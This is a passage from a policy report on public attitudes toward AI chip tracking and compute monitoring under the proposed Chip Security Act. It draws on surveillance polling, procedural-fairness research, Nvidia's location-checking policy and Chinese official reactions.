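| TechNet | November 22–24, 2025; 1,978 registered voters | One national AI policy | 75% in favor |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025; 14,239 people in seven countries | Safety or innovation first | Safety, by 12 points |

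Data centers are becoming unpopular. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61 percent of Americans opposed having one built in their area, 12 points more than four months earlier. This opposition may make the public less sympathetic to an operator who turns inspectors away. But it would be a weak basis for consent to monitoring, because people can dislike a building's noise or power use without having thought about who should be able to read the data inside.

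### What makes surveillance more acceptable

Most research on public acceptance of monitoring concerns police and intelligence agencies watching people, so it applies only loosely to monitoring companies' chips. But it does test some safeguards that a monitoring law might include.

In July 2013, a few weeks after Edward Snowden's disclosures, the Pew Research Center randomly varied how it described the government's collection of phone and email data to survey respondents. The program had 37 percent support when the description mentioned court approval, compared with 25 percent when it did not. Mentioning terrorism as the purpose raised support from 26 to 35 percent. More people opposed the program than favored it under every description.

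The effect of court approval on public support should worry civil libertarians as well as encourage them. The real phone program had the approval of a secret court that usually heard only one side. Many people reassured by the words "court approval" probably imagined a more demanding review. A law that let judges approve chip inspections without really reviewing them might raise public support just as much.

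Public support for monitoring depends on who is being monitored. In a Pew survey of 475 adults in the winter of 2014–15, 82 percent accepted monitoring of terrorism suspects' communications, but only 40 percent accepted monitoring of American citizens' communications. About half thought it acceptable to monitor someone who had used encryption software to hide files. An AI developer that uses confidential computing to protect its model might therefore get less public sympathy than it expects.

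People also distinguish between businesses and individuals. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, asked people called for jury duty to rate how intrusive they found different searches. They rated government access to a person's bank records as almost as intrusive as a search of a bedroom, and access to corporate records as much less so. The Supreme Court's decision in *Miller*, which left bank records unprotected, fits poorly with the first rating. The lower rating for corporate records suggests that the public would tolerate a demand for a cloud company's invoices more readily than a demand for a hobbyist's.

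Evidence on public attitudes to data retention comes mainly from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues asked British adults whether they would accept phone tracking to find people who had been near someone infected. More accepted it when told that the government would have to stop the tracking and delete the data after six months. The researchers added this condition in follow-up questions, which may have nudged people to change their answers.

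The same year, Baobao Zhang and colleagues tested six features of an imaginary contact-tracing app on about 2,000 Americans. Only storing the data on users' own phones instead of a central server clearly made people more willing to download it. For chips, the equivalent would be the truck-logger design, which leaves the records with the company being tracked.

Independent oversight has weaker experimental support. In 2014 a European research project called SurPRISE brought together about 2,000 people in nine countries to discuss security technologies, and found that those who trusted the institutions using a technology were more willing to accept it. But people who trust an institution may be more inclined to approve of whatever it does, and the project did not establish that adding an oversight board creates trust among people who lack it.

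### Fair procedure and compliance

*Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, draws on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, about half of whom researchers interviewed again a year later. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

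Tyler considers treatment fair when people can tell their side and officials apply rules neutrally, show respect and seem to have honest motives. Several legal safeguards in the inspection cases provide some of this. A neutral plan for choosing sites shows a company that nobody singled it out, and precompliance review gives it a chance to object.

In 2009, Tyler, Aziz Huq and Stephen Schulhofer studied 300 Muslim Americans in New York, when many had reason to think the police were watching their communities. Those who thought the police made and carried out counterterrorism policy fairly were more willing to cooperate, including by reporting possible threats. This finding matters for chips because investigators may depend on tips, as they did in the New Jersey smuggling case.

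Chicago and New York residents who thought well of the police may have differed from others in ways the interviews missed, so experiments are more informative. One experiment in Queensland, Australia, used random breath tests, which resemble regulatory inspections because the police stop drivers without suspecting them. At 30 of 60 roadside operations, officers followed a script in which they told drivers that the stop was random, explained the reason for the tests and invited questions. In a questionnaire, those drivers rated the encounter and the police more highly than other drivers did, but only about one in eight drivers returned it. When researchers tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers who got the new treatment were less satisfied than the others.

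A 2013 review by Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues combined studies of police programs that used such methods. The programs raised the odds of compliance or cooperation by about 60 percent on average. They also seemed to increase perceived legitimacy, but that result was too uncertain to rule out no effect. This uncertainty is a problem for the theory that fairness works mainly by creating legitimacy.

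Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that researchers had shown that fair treatment, legitimacy and compliance are associated, but not that fair treatment causes the other two. People who already respect the law may both obey it and remember the police as fair. Tyler called their conclusion a rush to judgment. Robert MacCoun had made a different criticism in 2005, that fair procedures can persuade people to accept decisions that are bad for them. On that view, a company's cooperation with inspectors would not show that the inspections were justified.

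Companies may also respond differently from drivers. The best evidence comes from Australian nursing homes, where John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that compliance improved more after inspectors treated managers as trustworthy. Data center operators might also comply more if inspectors explained their purpose and protected trade secrets, though a smuggler who stands to make millions probably would not.

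### Companies, customers and China

Chip tracking would affect foreign buyers, who cannot vote on it. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, argues in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a mandate would make foreign buyers see American chips as tools of the US government, and that Chinese companies would then advertise their own chips as "tracking-free". He accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify chip locations, but would prefer that Congress give the Commerce Department more staff to enforce the existing rules.

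Supporters expect the opposite effect on sales. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) argues that Washington will allow more exports if it is confident about where the chips end up. Six technology-tracking firms endorsed the bill in June 2026, according to the OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026) reports that they predict faster export approvals, larger deals and access to more markets. A mandate could financially benefit these firms and hurt some of Flynn's members.

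The two sides are partly describing different people, since verification could reassure American officials enough to approve a sale while making the buyer less eager. Flynn points to governments that have already banned official use of some American software. Those bans show that distrust exists, but not that chip tracking would add much to it. A buyer who needs the fastest chips may accept a location check but still object to workload verification.

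Nvidia's position on chip smuggling has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." That summer the company campaigned publicly against back doors and kill switches. Foster recalls that its representatives privately agreed that they could carry out the tracking measures. Newsroom America notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. On December 3, 2026, Huang told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

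Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its location-checking software. The software had been optional and already covered more than 100,000 chips. Customers can use its records to show Commerce Department auditors where their chips are. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that called the policy a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for the Senate hearing, describes the tool as a way to detect and prevent smuggling.

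The announcement weakens the claim that location checks are unworkable, and it will test Flynn's prediction, because foreign cloud companies can now decide whether to keep buying. It also means that a supplier's conditions of sale may give the government much of what the Chip Security Act would provide. The affected companies will have had no vote or public comment period on the rule, and their main way to object will be to buy from someone else.

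China's official complaints have been mostly about trade and sovereignty. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures in the US defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On November 16, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips, which also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. China's foreign ministry called such restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry*), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

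Commentary in Chinese state media has used the language of civil liberties more directly. In *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, Durdu warns against "unchecked surveillance" and suggests that hidden trackers in shipments would enforce export rules better than features inside chips. Chinese authorities had summoned ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to explain their reliance on Nvidia's H20 chips. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so these warnings serve its industrial policy whether or not officials believe them, but they can still put off foreign buyers.

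### Will narrow monitoring stay narrow?

Supporters of compute monitoring think it can keep public trust if it covers only a few large sites and collects little from each. They can point to Heim and colleagues' proposal to exempt small-scale computing, and to later drafts of the Chip Security Act, which made hardware location checks optional. The Foundation for American Innovation says timing checks are typically off by about 60 miles, so they can identify a country but not a building. Research on acceptance also supports their view, since people object less to monitoring of a business or a suspect than to monitoring of the general public.

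Some of their assurances go further than the bill does. *The Chip Security Act*, by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring one. Chipmakers could still add a kill switch, and Congress could later require one without repealing anything.

Critics expect the tools to be used against ordinary users and political targets. Alec Muffett, a security engineer and blogger, responded to Heim and colleagues by predicting laws on how much computing power people may have at home, and compared their ideas to the encryption disputes of the 1990s. No American law sets such a limit, but the article he was answering went well beyond counting chips to discuss limiting the connections between them, which would make large systems harder to build, and letting several parties cast digital "votes"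 and "vetoes" on how people use large amounts of computing power.

Legislators have also begun to consider monitoring more than a chip's location. Shortly before the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the Chip Security Act, Flynn wrote that the latest version raised the possibility of workload verification, which Huizenga's August 2025 draft had not listed. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips and a check before a chip could connect. Whoever ran that check could stop a chip from working by refusing permission, so the system would work much like a kill switch. Foster also cosponsors the Chip Security Act, whose supporters insist that it only verifies locations.

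The fear of political targeting rests mainly on earlier programs, such as the FBI's improper searches for campaign donors and protesters in data collected under Section 702. More recently, in the Anthropic dispute, the government threatened an AI company with powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. In the February poll, 47 percent called penalizing Anthropic government overreach, while 29 percent thought it necessary for national security. But critics have not yet shown that anyone has used a chip-location check against a hobbyist or a political opponent.

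Supporters have better evidence than critics about what people will accept when a monitoring program starts, but worse evidence about how such programs develop over time. Public opposition may not keep a program within the limits people first accepted, because opinions about surveillance depend partly on who is in power. In January 2006, under President Bush, Pew found that 75 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats thought the NSA's surveillance program was acceptable. In June 2013, under President Obama, 52 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats said the same of the NSA's phone-records program. The two questions described different programs, but Democrats were much more willing to accept the later one, even though it covered millions of people who were not suspected of anything.
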